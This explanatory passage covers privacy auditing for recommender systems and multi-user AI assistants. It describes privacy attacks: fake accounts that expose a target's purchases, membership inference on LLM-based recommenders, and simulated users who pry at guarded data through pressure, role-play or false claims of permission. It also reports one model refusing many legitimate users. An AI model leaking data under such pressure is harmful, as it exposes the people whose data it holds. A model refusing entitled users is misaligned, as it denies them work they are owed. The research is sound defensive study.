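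An auditor can also use the lemma by listing every route by which one person's data can affect what another person gets. If all of them pass through a differentially private message, joint privacy follows, whatever the agent does with its own user's data. A single route that bypasses the message voids the argument. The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, and Hsu and colleagues leave open how much more joint privacy allows.

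### When there isn't enough to go round

So far, one user's dinner has not affected anyone else's, but it does when users compete for the same thing. Suppose a kitchen makes one low-salt dinner a night. If the agent tells a user who asks for it that it has gone, that user learns that somebody else wanted it, and in a small office may well know who.

Hsu and colleagues study the general problem, in which a central system allocates several types of goods, with s copies of each, among n people. Each person assigns each good a private value between 0 and 1, and the system tries to maximise the total value. It cannot do this well under standard differential privacy, even with unlimited copies. If each person wants one of two goods and the system usually gives people what they want, the allocation reveals most people's preferences. This is the same argument as in the vegan and meat-eater example,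 and it gives the same minimum error.

Under joint privacy, the problem is trivial when copies are unlimited, because everyone can take their favourite good. For the more interesting cases in between, Hsu and colleagues simulate an auction. All prices start at zero. Anyone not holding a copy bids for the good whose value to them most exceeds its price, and the most recent bidders for each good hold its available copies. A good's price rises as bids for it accumulate. Nobody pays these prices, which only steer people towards different goods.

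The system counts the bids with noisy counters like the ones in the bandit algorithm, and the resulting price history is the billboard. Each person can use the prices and their own values to work out which good they got. Because the counts are noisy, the system might promise too many copies of a good, so it holds a few back. It also stops the auction once few people are still bidding, which limits how many bids any one person can make and therefore how much noise is needed to hide them.

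The method achieves a total value within αn of the best possible if the number of copies of each good is at least of order 1/(α³ε), multiplied by logarithmic factors. Those factors and the constants are so large that, for a loss of a tenth of a point per person at an epsilon of 1, the theorem requires more copies of each good than there are people on Earth. A real system might do much better than this worst-case bound. The theorem shows that private allocation is possible in principle, but it gives little reassurance where supply is small, as in a town with forty dentists.

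Scarcity itself is an obstacle to privacy, which Hsu and colleagues prove using what they call spy bidders. Suppose there are two goods with s copies each, and one real bidder strongly wants one of them. Which one is the secret. Add s spies who all slightly prefer the same good, chosen at random. If the spies prefer the good that the real bidder doesn't want, there are enough copies for all of them. If they prefer the one the real bidder wants, the best allocation gives the real bidder a copy and leaves one spy without. The spies can therefore learn the secret by comparing what they received.

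Hsu and colleagues have the spies use a cruder rule than this. When all the spies get the same good, they guess that the real bidder wanted the other one, and otherwise they toss a coin. With an ideal allocation, this rule is right about three times in four. Joint privacy with an epsilon and delta of 0.1 limits its success rate to about 57%. A private system must therefore give some people the wrong good, and to keep the average loss below α it needs at least on the order of 1/√α copies. This is far below the 1/α³ for the auction, and their paper does not close the gap.

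When there is only one copy of each good, the prices can't be private either. If two people want the same item, only a high price will deter one of them, and that price reveals what they wanted.

An auditor should therefore ask whether an agent's users compete for a limited supply. Giving one person a song or search result takes nothing from another. But when the agent books appointments, restaurant tables or last-minute flights, serving one user better can leave another worse off, even though each user sees only their own result.

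### Recommendations that depend on a few people

One person's preferences can show up in another person's results even when nothing is scarce. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma, 2011) gives the example of a shop that recommends to each customer what their friends have bought. If a customer has only one friend, the recommendations reveal that friend's purchases.

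Machanavajjhala and colleagues model a network in which the links between people, or between people and products, are private. The system recommends one item in the network to one user, based only on the links. A common method scores candidates by the number of neighbours they share with the user. Accuracy is the average score of the system's recommendations divided by the best available score. For their sharpest results, the researchers exclude the recipient's own links from the privacy guarantee, because the recipient already knows them. Joint privacy includes the same exception, but it does not help much here.

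The argument runs as follows. In a large network, a handful of candidates are good and almost all the rest are useless. An accurate system must usually recommend a good one, which leaves only a tiny probability to share among the millions of others. Pick a useless candidate with a very low probability. By adding or removing some number of links, t, one could turn it into the best candidate of all, and the system would then have to recommend it more often than any other. Each change of a link can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, so t changes can multiply it by at most e^(εt). If the ratio between the two probabilities is Γ, then

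ε ≥ (ln Γ)/t

In a network of 400 million members with 100 good candidates, where promoting a useless candidate takes 150 changes, no system with an epsilon of 0.1 can guarantee an accuracy above 0.46. When candidates are scored by the number of shared neighbours, the number of changes needed is roughly the number of neighbours the recipient has. For somebody with 20 neighbours, the ceiling is about 0.01. The ceiling is lowest for people with few connections, who probably need recommendations most.

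Machanavajjhala and colleagues tested the bound on two networks whose links were already public. One was a network of 7,115 users built from votes in Wikipedia's elections for administrators. At an epsilon of 1, at least 30% of these users could not get an accuracy of 0.4 from any private system. The other was a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts, where 95% could not reach 0.03 at the same epsilon. With epsilon relaxed to 3, 79% of the accounts still could not reach 0.3.

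Joint privacy reduces the bandit agent's performance much less than a friend-based recommender's, because each of the agent's recommendations draws on many more people. The agent learns weights that are common to all users, so each person has little influence and a little noise hides it. A friend-based recommender is useful because it passes on what a few particular people did, so noise that hides those people also hides the recommendation. The bounds apply only to systems that use nothing but links. A system that also used the recipient's own history could fall back on that without reducing anyone else's privacy.

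### Working out purchases from recommendation lists

In 2011, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* that a system without added noise can be unsafe even when it draws on thousands of customers. They studied the "customers who bought this also bought" lists that shops compile from everyone's purchases and show to any visitor.

Their attacker knows some of what a person has bought, perhaps from reviews the person has posted, and watches the lists attached to those items. When the person buys something new, that item becomes slightly more associated with their earlier purchases, so it may enter or climb several of those lists at about the same time. Many customers own any one of the known items, but few own all of them, so a simultaneous rise suggests that this person bought the new item.

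On LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing books, the method could be tuned to make 58 guesses per user with half of them right, or 6 per user with 90% right. That test covered three very active users over four months. In a larger simulation using film ratings released by Netflix, the attack recovered 4.5% of a month's new ratings at 90% accuracy for users with at least 100 publicly known ratings. On Amazon, the attackers had no purchase records, so they could check an inference only by waiting to see whether the customer reviewed the item. In one case, a film appeared in the lists for five items that a customer had reviewed, and he reviewed the film within a month. A few successes like this show that the attack can work on a large shop, but give little indication of how often it does.

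The attack reveals more about a person than a prediction of their tastes would. On Hunch, a site that asked its members multiple-choice questions about themselves, Calandrino and colleagues compared it with a statistical predictor that had the same published data. For simulated members, the attack got about 74% of the hidden answers right and the predictor 34%. The attack depends on the person's own record, so it fails on anyone whose data isn't in the system, even if many similar people are in it. Joint privacy limits this kind of inference but doesn't limit prediction from general patterns. If a model learns that most people who buy a certain cookbook are vegan, an observer can apply that to a buyer who never used the service.

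Calandrino and colleagues also describe a more direct attack on recommenders that find the customers most similar to each user and suggest what those customers bought. The attacker opens several fake accounts and gives each the same purchase history, made up of items they know the target bought. About eight items are enough in a system with hundreds of thousands of users. The customers most similar to each fake account are then the other fake accounts and the target, so any recommended item that the fake accounts don't already have must have come from the target. The observer in this attack is another user looking at their own recommendations, and the fake accounts are the kind of conspiracy that joint privacy guards against.

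They suggest some simple remedies, such as shortening shops' lists, since the lower places are the most sensitive to a single purchase, or updating the lists for obscure items only a few times a year. Last.fm, a music service, refreshed all its lists together, typically once a month, and the attack was noticeably weaker there, though the site also changed its algorithm during the test. Each remedy makes the recommendations a little staler or narrower. In 2011, building a differentially private recommender that updated continuously was still an open problem. Shariff and Sheffet's agent updates continuously, but it shows each user one suggestion and doesn't publish a list for every item in a catalogue.

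Later research has concentrated on membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a system's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that look for a person's whole history, a single purchase, or a link between two people. Learning that somebody uses a shop is usually harmless, but learning that their record includes a particular medical product may not be.

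The survey also explains that such attacks are hard to evaluate because two people with similar tastes get similar recommendations even if the system trained on data from only one of them, and popular items are recommended to everyone. A recommendation that matches someone's history is therefore weak evidence that their data produced it. The cleanest test is to run the system with and without the person's record and compare what other users see, which is the same comparison described in the definition of joint privacy.

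The older way to attack a recommender was to train an imitation of it and study how the imitation treated people in its training data. *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025) finds this less effective against recommenders built on large language models and introduces a stronger attack based on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

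Language models can also reveal users' data without being trained on it. Some recommenders include real users' histories in the model's instructions as examples of good recommendations. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recommendations reveal whose histories were used. Using recent open models and three well-known datasets, they concluded that the threat is realistic. A prompt has room for only a few people's histories, so each can strongly influence the output, much as a single friend does in a social recommender. The developer can avoid this by using invented examples or by showing the model only the history of the user it is serving.

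## Checking what people who share one assistant see

Joint differential privacy assumes that the agent shows each action only to the person it serves. This assumption fails when a family shares a smart speaker, or when an assistant answers for its user in a group chat. Everyone present gets the same reply, which may draw on things that only some of them have told the assistant.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one person that end up involving others. Some people who shared an account deleted their histories, edited their prompts or moved to a private account because they expected the others to look. Parents read their children's histories, and private questions about a disagreement could come up again in the argument. The review lists 118 risks, only 32 of which had a response that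 anyone had built or tested.

### Listing every fact and every recipient

An auditor can start with a grid with a row for each private fact the agent holds and a column for each person who might receive it. Five facts and 12 people in a group chat make 60 pairs, compared with five when the agent talks to one person. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues point out in *MuPPET* (2026) that a single wrong pair is a leak. If an agent judges each pair correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 95% of the time but all 60 right only 55%.

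A message to the whole chat may include a fact only if every member may appropriately know it. If eleven colleagues may know that the user is pregnant but one may not, the agent has to leave the pregnancy out.

The next step is to mark each pair. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) follows contextual integrity and uses two separate labels, one for whether the task needs the fact and one for whether this person may have it. A manager might be entitled to know about a medical appointment, but someone arranging a meeting needs only "busy from 10 to 11". Such a fact is best split into two rows, one for the hours and one for the reason. The marks are partly a matter of opinion. Human annotators agreed with the paper's labels in 86.5% of cases for what the task needed and 80.6% for who could see it.

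The auditor then runs the agent and looks for forbidden pairs in its replies, in any memory that serves more than one person, and in messages between agents.

### Replies in a group chat

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested replies using 562 synthetic workplace chats. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20, using notes that mix sensitive and practical details about that person. For example, a note might link a chronic illness to a wish to avoid extra work. The chat ends with a colleague asking a reasonable question, and a careless answer would mention the illness.

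The study compared two versions of the chats to isolate the effect of the group. One version told the model that only the person asking would see its answer, and the other told it that the whole group would. Both included a note on who should not get the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 14% of one-to-one replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% and 23%. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in more than 60% of replies in both versions.

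The researchers also asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats to find out why the models leaked information. The small Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely did. Most of the leaks from GPT-5.5 and Gemini came from misjudging what was suitable for the whole group, or occurred even though the model had answered every question correctly.

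Much of this is excess leakage, because the assistant could leave out the reason and say only that its user can't take on more work. That may still suggest an illness, but a colleague planning the workload has to know whether the user can take on more.

### Shared memory and messages between agents

A test that checks only replies can miss facts that reach the wrong person by other routes. In the 265 scenarios of *PiSAs*, a team shares one system to make a decision, such as whether to discharge a patient, and different members hold different relevant facts. Because Gupta and colleagues wrote every scenario so that the system could reach the right decision without improper disclosure, any leak is excess leakage.

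They tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with a strong instruction to protect privacy. A single agent with everyone's data brought up 36.8% of the facts it should have left out, averaged over the models. When each person had an agent that could see only their data, and all messages went through a coordinator, the figure was 26.4%. When those agents could message one another directly, it was 19.0%. These figures count a fact as leaked if it came up in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

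Even with separate agents, team members received 10% to 34% of the facts that should have been withheld from them, depending on the model and the arrangement. Separate agents leaked less than a single agent partly because they shared less of everything. Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of the facts it needed when it held all the data, but 67.5% when agents had to ask one another.

Gupta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol's agents private memories and a shared one. Under the strongest privacy instruction, the share of improper facts that appeared in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, but the agents also sent fewer messages because they could look things up. Across the privacy instructions, the share of facts reaching the wrong person rose from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with it. An auditor who read only the messages would have concluded that the memory improved privacy.

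A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent brought up 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something the task needed. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the rows where a private reason accompanies a useful fact.

Two other studies also found problems with pooled information. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested shared agents in virtual environments. Access to several users' profiles helped the agents work out who was who, but led them to use more information that nobody had revealed in the conversation. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory shared by several people, tests deletion as well as access. It found that memory designs that do well on ordinary recall tests are still brittle when several people share them.

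### Longer conversations

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, partly on how well they guard data such as a salary database. Several simulated users talk to the assistant over ten rounds. Some are entitled to the data, while others try to get it through pressure, role-play or false claims of permission. The repeated rounds revealed declines that a single question would have missed. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and then stayed there.

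GPT-5.2 kept a perfect privacy score throughout but scored only 61 for helping users entitled to the data. GLM-5.3 scored 98 for privacy and 93 for helpfulness, so most of GPT-5.2's refusals were unnecessary.

The presence of other users may not cause the decline. Yang and colleagues reran the conversations for four models with only one user present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score then fell by 7 points over the conversation instead of 20. The other three models leaked more when alone with an attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of these conversations, but never when legitimate users were also present. An auditor should therefore test both situations.

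### Instructions and filters

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be discreet. In Ruzzetti and colleagues' main test, which included no note about the user's wishes, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of group chats. Their strictest privacy instruction reduced this to 9%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%. When the instructions took the model through its privacy reasoning step by step, it leaked in 13% of chats and gave useful answers in 72%. The strict instruction helped smaller models less. It reduced Qwen3 8B's leaks from 69% of chats to 58%.

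Filters on what the agent passes on have a similar drawback. Gupta and colleagues tested two with a single agent, and both cut improper facts to about 6%. But the better filter let through only 78% of the facts the task needed, while GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter gathered 97%.

Yang and colleagues instead filtered out requests from users with less authority before the model saw them and, in a separate test, gave the model a written policy on whose instructions take priority. These tests measured how accurately the models carried out instructions, not how well they protected privacy. The filter raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15 points but gave Qwen3-30B no clear benefit. The written policy clearly helped one of four models and clearly hurt another. If these methods can't reliably make models follow the right user's request, there is little reason to rely on them alone to keep information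 from users who shouldn't have it.

### Keeping facts away from the model

A model can't repeat a fact it never received, so the stronger remedies control what it receives. The simplest is to give each conversation its own memory. This stops facts from crossing between conversations, but it withholds facts people are entitled to. Someone who heard about a new deadline in a group chat will expect the assistant to remember it when they ask in private. The separation also has to extend to the underlying software. Chen and colleagues cite an application whose users had separate sessions but shared a cache that didn't distinguish between them.

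*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes keeping one memory and labelling each record with the people who were present when the agent stored it. A record may enter the model's context only if everyone who will see the reply was present then. For example, the agent can use something said in a chat with Alice and Bob when it later talks to Bob alone, but it can't use something Alice told it in private when Bob is present. If the agent can't tell who is present, it uses only public records.

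Summaries of these records need labels too. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), a summary that combines several records is available only to people who were in the audience of every record it combines. Only an explicit decision about a particular record can widen that record's audience.

Liu tested this on 10,000 synthetic histories. None of the 200,000 contexts produced from labelled memories contained a forbidden record, whereas 82% of contexts did when the agent retrieved whatever seemed relevant. The zero follows from the rule, so it shows only that the software applied the rule correctly. More informatively, the labels didn't make the memory less useful. Labelled memories found 97% of the relevant records that the people present were entitled to, compared with 74% for separate memories and 67% for unrestricted retrieval, where records about other people crowded out the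 right ones.

The rule depends on knowing who is present, which is hard for a smart speaker in a kitchen. Chen and colleagues describe voice assistants that mistook someone nearby for the main user. The rule can also block harmless uses. If the owner has told Alice and Bob the same news separately, the agent still can't mention it when they are together.

The rule also limits personalisation. If the owner has told only the agent about a kidney disease, the agent can't use this when it helps a group choose a restaurant. The owner would have to release something narrower to the group, such as "needs low-salt dishes". *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a family's agents ask for such permission in conversation. For example, an agent acting as a teenager's therapist would ask before passing anything to the agent that manages the household.

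A private reply has only one recipient, so the 60 pairs become five, but the agent can still tell that person too much. In Ruzzetti and colleagues' one-to-one version, the models still leaked in 10% to 64% of replies. Yang and colleagues also gave each user a private session, but the model read everyone's messages together and could pass facts between users. Private replies work better with labelled memory, because the agent then has only records the recipient was already entitled to see.

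### When a joint decision gives a preference away

None of these remedies helps when the decision itself reveals what someone wanted. Suppose Maya and Tom each privately tell a shared assistant whether they prefer Thai or Italian food. Each is equally likely to prefer either, and neither knows the other's preference. If they agree, the assistant books a restaurant of that kind. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to choose between the two.

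Say Tom wants Thai. If the assistant books Italian, he knows that Maya wanted Italian, because it would never overrule them both. If it books Thai, either Maya wanted Thai too or she lost the toss. It is twice as likely that she wanted Thai, so Tom's probability that she did rises from 1/2 to 2/3. He has 0.92 bits of uncertainty left when the assistant books Thai, which happens three evenings in four, and none when it books Italian, so the average is 0.69 bits. Tom started with one bit of uncertainty, so he learns 0.31 bits on average.

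Maya learns the same amount about Tom. A stranger who sees them enter the restaurant learns only 0.19 bits about Maya's preference, because the stranger doesn't know what Tom wanted.

Changing the rule can shift this leakage from one person to the other:

| Rule | Tom learns | Maya learns | Evenings at a place neither wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin if they disagree | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | none |
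| Tom decides if they disagree | 0 bits | 1 bit | none |
| Ignore both and always toss a coin | 0 bits | 0 bits | 25% |

No rule can protect both Tom and Maya while always booking what they want when they agree. When both want Thai, the assistant has to book Thai. For Tom to learn nothing about Maya's choice, it must also book Thai when he wants it and she doesn't. The same applies when he wants Italian, so the booking always matches his wish and Maya learns it exactly. This trade-off depends on there being only two restaurants. If a third served both cuisines and suited them equally well, the assistant could book it every time and neither would learn anything.

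A shared thermostat can reveal even more. If it averages two people's preferred temperatures and settles on 20 degrees, someone who asked for 18 knows the other asked for 22. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) makes the same point about the average of two salaries. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, lets people calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs, but it doesn't hide what the result implies about them. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) calls this "acceptable leakage". Larger groups offer some protection. With three people, each learns only the total of the other two temperatures, unless two of them share their preferences to work out the third.

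How a group decides also affects how much its decisions reveal about its members. *DeepGroup* (Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari, 2021) trained a neural network to infer people's preferences from the decisions of groups they had belonged to, using groups simulated from real preference data. The network did best when groups had decided by plurality vote, even though that method uses only each person's first choice. Collecting less information from each person therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision will reveal less about them.

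## Checking what the operator sees

Keeping a fact from the wrong housemate does not keep it from the company whose servers store it. The operator usually has the widest view of any observer. For the dinner agent, an auditor might list these channels:

- the user's requests in their own words, which often include reasons the restaurant never hears
- the agent's memory, which may state the dietary requirement outright
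- tool calls, such as a search of the user's mailbox for old restaurant receipts, and whatever the search returned
- the order itself, with its address and time
- feedback, such as a complaint that the soup was too salty

Any one of these channels could give the operator all 3 bits about the user's requirement, so closing one may achieve little while the others stay open.

### Who else can read the operator's records

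Other people may later see what the operator sees now. In *PROMPTPET*, Yang and Iqbal (2026) describe several ways this could happen. Human reviewers and safety teams may keep conversations after the user has deleted them, a company may be legally required to preserve them, and outside services may receive copies.

A buyer may also take over the records. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. After filing for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it proposed to auction its platform, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, as IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported. The sale also covered users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to flagged users.

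In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, forty-two state attorneys general objected that the proposed agreement did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data afterwards, including selling it. According to IBTimes UK, the agreement also did not require the buyer to honour the company's privacy commitments or users' deletion requests. The attorneys general wanted at least children's chats and other sensitive data left out.

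On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* put the bid's total value at $32 million and reported that a judge still had to approve the sale, with a hearing due the following Monday. The company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the deal "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". User information moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but the accounts and data of under-18s are not transferred.

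The statement and the objection are compatible, because the company describes why the buyer is getting the data, while the attorneys general were worried about what the buyer could do with it later. Leaving out minors' accounts meets part of their demand, but adults' conversations about illness or self-harm would still go to the buyer. An auditor should therefore treat a privacy policy as a promise by the current owner, and ask what data a later owner would find on the servers.

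### Whether the operator needs to know

A restaurant must know which dish to cook, but the operator only supplies software and computing power. With existing cryptographic methods, the operator could in principle run the agent on data that stays encrypted throughout and return an order that only the user's device can decrypt. It would see the same kind of unreadable message for every user, so the minimum leakage to the operator is zero at full quality. Anything it learns is excess leakage, unless its role requires it to see the action, for example because it places the order itself.

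Calculating on encrypted data takes far more computing power than ordinary calculation, so companies and researchers have looked for protections that need less. These differ in whom the user still has to trust. The differences are clearest for an agent that learns from many users, because researchers have worked out how much regret each protection adds.

### Learning from people who don't trust the operator

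Joint differential privacy relies on a trusted operator. Under local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the operator never holds the raw data.

The coin-toss survey about tax evasion shows how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose a million people take part, with an epsilon of 1.1. If a trusted pollster collects honest answers and adds the standard kind of noise once, to the total, the published count is typically off by about one person. If every respondent tosses coins instead, the estimate is typically off by about 870. The individual errors largely cancel out, but the remaining error grows with the square root of the number of people.

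*Locally Differentially Private (Contextual) Bandits Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2020) proved the first regret bounds for contextual bandits under local privacy. *On the Optimal Regret of Locally Private Linear Contextual Bandit* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2024) improved the regret rate.

Shuffling is a compromise in which each device adds a little noise to its report and sends it to a shuffler, a separate service that collects a batch of reports, puts them in random order and passes them on. The operator can't tell who sent which report, so each one needs less noise. According to Garcelon, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits*, a batch of size b strengthens the guarantee by a factor of about √b. Ignoring constants, an epsilon of 1 on the device becomes 0.01 from the operator's position if the batch has 10,000 reports.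 However, users have to trust the shuffler, and the agent learns nothing until a batch is full. Chowdhury and Zhou (2022), in *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits*, found a better rate for the same arrangement.

The table compares these results for the learning problem that Shariff and Sheffet studied, in which an agent serves n users in turn. The last column omits constants, logarithms, epsilon and the number of features, so it shows only how fast regret grows with n.

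| Protection | Whom the user must trust | Does the operator see the action? | Regret grows with | At a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the operator and other users | yes | √n | 1,000 |
| Joint (Shariff and Sheffet; Chen and colleagues) | the operator | yes | √n | 1,000 |
| Shuffled (Chowdhury and Zhou) | the shuffler | no | n^(3/5) | 4,000 |
| Shuffled (Garcelon and colleagues) | the shuffler | no | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
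| Local, 2020 (Zheng and colleagues) | nobody | no | n^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Local, 2024 (Li and colleagues) | nobody | no, if the user's device chooses | √n | 1,000 |
| Local, but the operator sees the action | nobody | yes | n | 1,000,000 |

These are the best rates each paper proved, and the true rate for an arrangement may be lower. Shuffling can't actually be harder than local privacy, because a locally private agent's reports can always be shuffled. The shuffled results are older and hold for any sequence of users, whereas the 2024 local result assumes that users arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Chowdhury and Zhou's rate of n^(3/5) also assumes that no user returns. With returning users it becomes n^(2/3), the same rate a trusted operator could achieve in their setting.

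The shuffled guarantee is also much weaker against someone who intercepts a report before it reaches the shuffler. With a million users and a target epsilon of 1, the version of Garcelon and colleagues' method whose regret grows as n^(2/3) gives an epsilon of about 10 against the interceptor. One user could then be 22,000 times as likely as another to send a given report. Lowering the interceptor's epsilon to 1 raises regret back to n^(3/4). Chowdhury and Zhou dispute part of the analysis behind these figures.

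### How the cost of local privacy fell

Zheng and colleagues conjectured that n^(3/4) was close to the best possible rate under local privacy. Rare cases make it hard to do better. Suppose a thousand of an agent's million users have an unusual dietary requirement. If the noise makes any count uncertain by about 870, the agent can hardly tell that these users exist, let alone learn what they like.

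Suppose an agent serves a million users and loses one point on each of the 1,000 it gets wrong, for a total loss of 1,000 points. Standard proofs square the errors, average them over all users and take the square root. The average squared error is 0.001 and its root is about 0.032, which comes to 32,000 points over a million users. This is the n^(3/4) rate, where n is the number of users. Li and colleagues proved that no analysis based on squared errors can do better under local privacy. They therefore used the average size of the errors, without squaring, and designed a learning method that sorts cases into finer groups as data comes in. This reduced the rate to √n.

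The 2024 bound also includes a factor of (log n)^d, where d is the number of features. With five features and a million users, this factor is about 500,000, which makes the bound larger than the most the agent could lose. In 2025, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a factor of d^(5/2), or about 56 in this example, using a computationally efficient algorithm.

Distrusting the operator still increases regret. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that any locally private agent must have regret of at least the order of d√n/ε. With five features, a million users and an epsilon of 0.1, the formula gives 50,000 points, while privacy adds 112 points to their bound for a trusted operator.

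### Why it matters where the agent chooses

Shariff and Sheffet proved that regret must grow in proportion to n if the privacy guarantee covers the current user's action. The local and shuffled results avoid this growth because the operator never sees the action.

Zheng and colleagues state this openly. Their agent chooses on the user's side and does not release its choice, and they treat only what is sent to the server as output. In both shuffled designs, the server sends its current model to the user's device. The device combines the model with the user's exact details, picks an action and sends back only a noisy record of what happened. In the local version of Chen and colleagues' method, the server likewise picks a rule for choosing and receives only a noisy observation of the outcome.

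The definition that Li and colleagues use allows the agent to choose with the user's exact details and requires noise in the record it keeps. The noise hides the details, the action and the reward, but the definition doesn't specify whose machine makes the choice. An operator could read every request in full, order the dinner, store only a noisy record and still satisfy the definition. An auditor who finds a claim of local differential privacy in an agent's documentation should therefore ask where the agent makes its choice.

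Some operators can't avoid seeing the action. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (Laro, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a music service that must count how often it plays each song to pay the artists. The researchers, who work at Apple, say the law does not permit adding noise to such counts. They rejected joint privacy because it protects people only from other users, and here the platform sees the output.

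Their design puts the noise into the choice itself:

1. The server draws up a shortlist using information that isn't about the user, such as the search term and the time of day.
2. The user's device scores the shortlist using personal data that stays on the device.
3. The device picks the top item with probability e^ε/(e^ε + a − 1), where a is the length of the shortlist, and otherwise picks one of the others at random.
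4. The server records exactly what the device showed.

The probability in step 3 equals the cap on correct private actions for the eight-dish menu, so regret again grows in proportion to n. At an epsilon of 5, the agent gets 4.5% of dinners wrong, or 45,000 in every million.

Laro and colleagues simulated the design on a public log of advertisements from Alibaba and on about 750,000 of Apple's search-advertising auctions. The results were worse than with no personalisation at an epsilon of 1, but close to full personalisation at 5. They differ because, under the formula, a device with 15 candidates shows its first choice 16% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 91% at 5. A shorter shortlist leaves fewer wrong items to pick, but if the server cuts too many items, the best one may not reach the device.

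An epsilon of 5 is weak protection on its own, since it lets a choice be up to 148 times as likely for one user as for another. Laro and colleagues therefore suggest shuffling the reports, so that the platform gets exact totals without knowing who saw what. Those totals are enough to pay musicians, but shuffling doesn't help an operator that places individual orders, such as dinners, because each order needs a delivery address.

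### Servers that their owner can't read

Another approach lets the model see everything but tries to lock the operator out of the machine. Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Both run models too large for a phone on specially secured servers. A request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The server's hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the software can't change. This is called attestation.
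2. The user's device checks that the signed result matches software it has reason to trust. Apple's devices check it against a public log.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only a server running that software can read it.
4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple gives its administrators no way to log in to these servers and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address. Google applies the same general idea to its Gemini models, which run on its own AI chips.

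The model works with the user's full request, so its answers needn't get worse. But users have to trust the maker of the hardware, which may also be the operator, as with Apple. A flaw in the approved software or physical tampering with the server could expose requests. The operator can still see when encrypted requests arrive and how large they are. Anything the agent sends to a restaurant or booking site also leaves the protected machine.

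Deleting everything after each request is also a problem for an agent that is supposed to remember its user. The memory has to stay on the user's device or in storage that only the user's keys can open, in which case a court or a buyer of the company would find little to read. A new owner could release software that keeps records, but under Apple's system it would have to appear in the public log, where an inspector might notice the change.

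### Looking something up without revealing what

Sometimes an agent only needs to fetch a record, such as a restaurant's menu, from an operator's database. Private information retrieval lets it do this without revealing which record it fetches.

Suppose two companies hold identical copies of eight menus, and the user's device wants the fifth. The device tosses a coin for each menu to make a random list, which it sends to one company. It sends the other company the same list, but with menu five removed if it was there and added if it wasn't. Each company combines the menus on its list bit by bit, returning a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1 and a 0 elsewhere. The device then combines the two replies in the same way. Every menu except the fifth went into both replies or neither, so it cancels out and only the fifth is left.

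Each company sees a random list and can't learn the device's choice from it. But if the companies compare lists, they can see which menu the device wanted. A version that uses encryption needs only one company, and Apple uses it to let iPhones identify unknown callers.

Private retrieval takes extra work. In the example, each company has to combine four menus on average to deliver one. A single server with an ordinary database has to process every record for each lookup, because skipping one would show that the user didn't want it. Private retrieval also protects only the lookup, so if the agent then orders through the same operator, the operator sees the dish.

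### Rewriting the prompt

Users can also alter what they send without the operator's cooperation. *PROMPTPET* tests a program that runs on the user's computer and edits each prompt before it reaches a chatbot. In one example, a 35-year-old in Mountain View who has recently been diagnosed with depression asks for a therapist nearby. Removing the age and the town would still leave the request for a therapist, which gives away the most sensitive fact.

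The program finds the sensitive parts of the prompt and estimates how much each one matters to the answer. It then deletes each part, makes it more general, replaces it with something similar, or keeps it and adds a decoy. In the example, the decoy is a request for a dentist. The chatbot answers both requests, and the program removes the answer about dentists before the user sees it.

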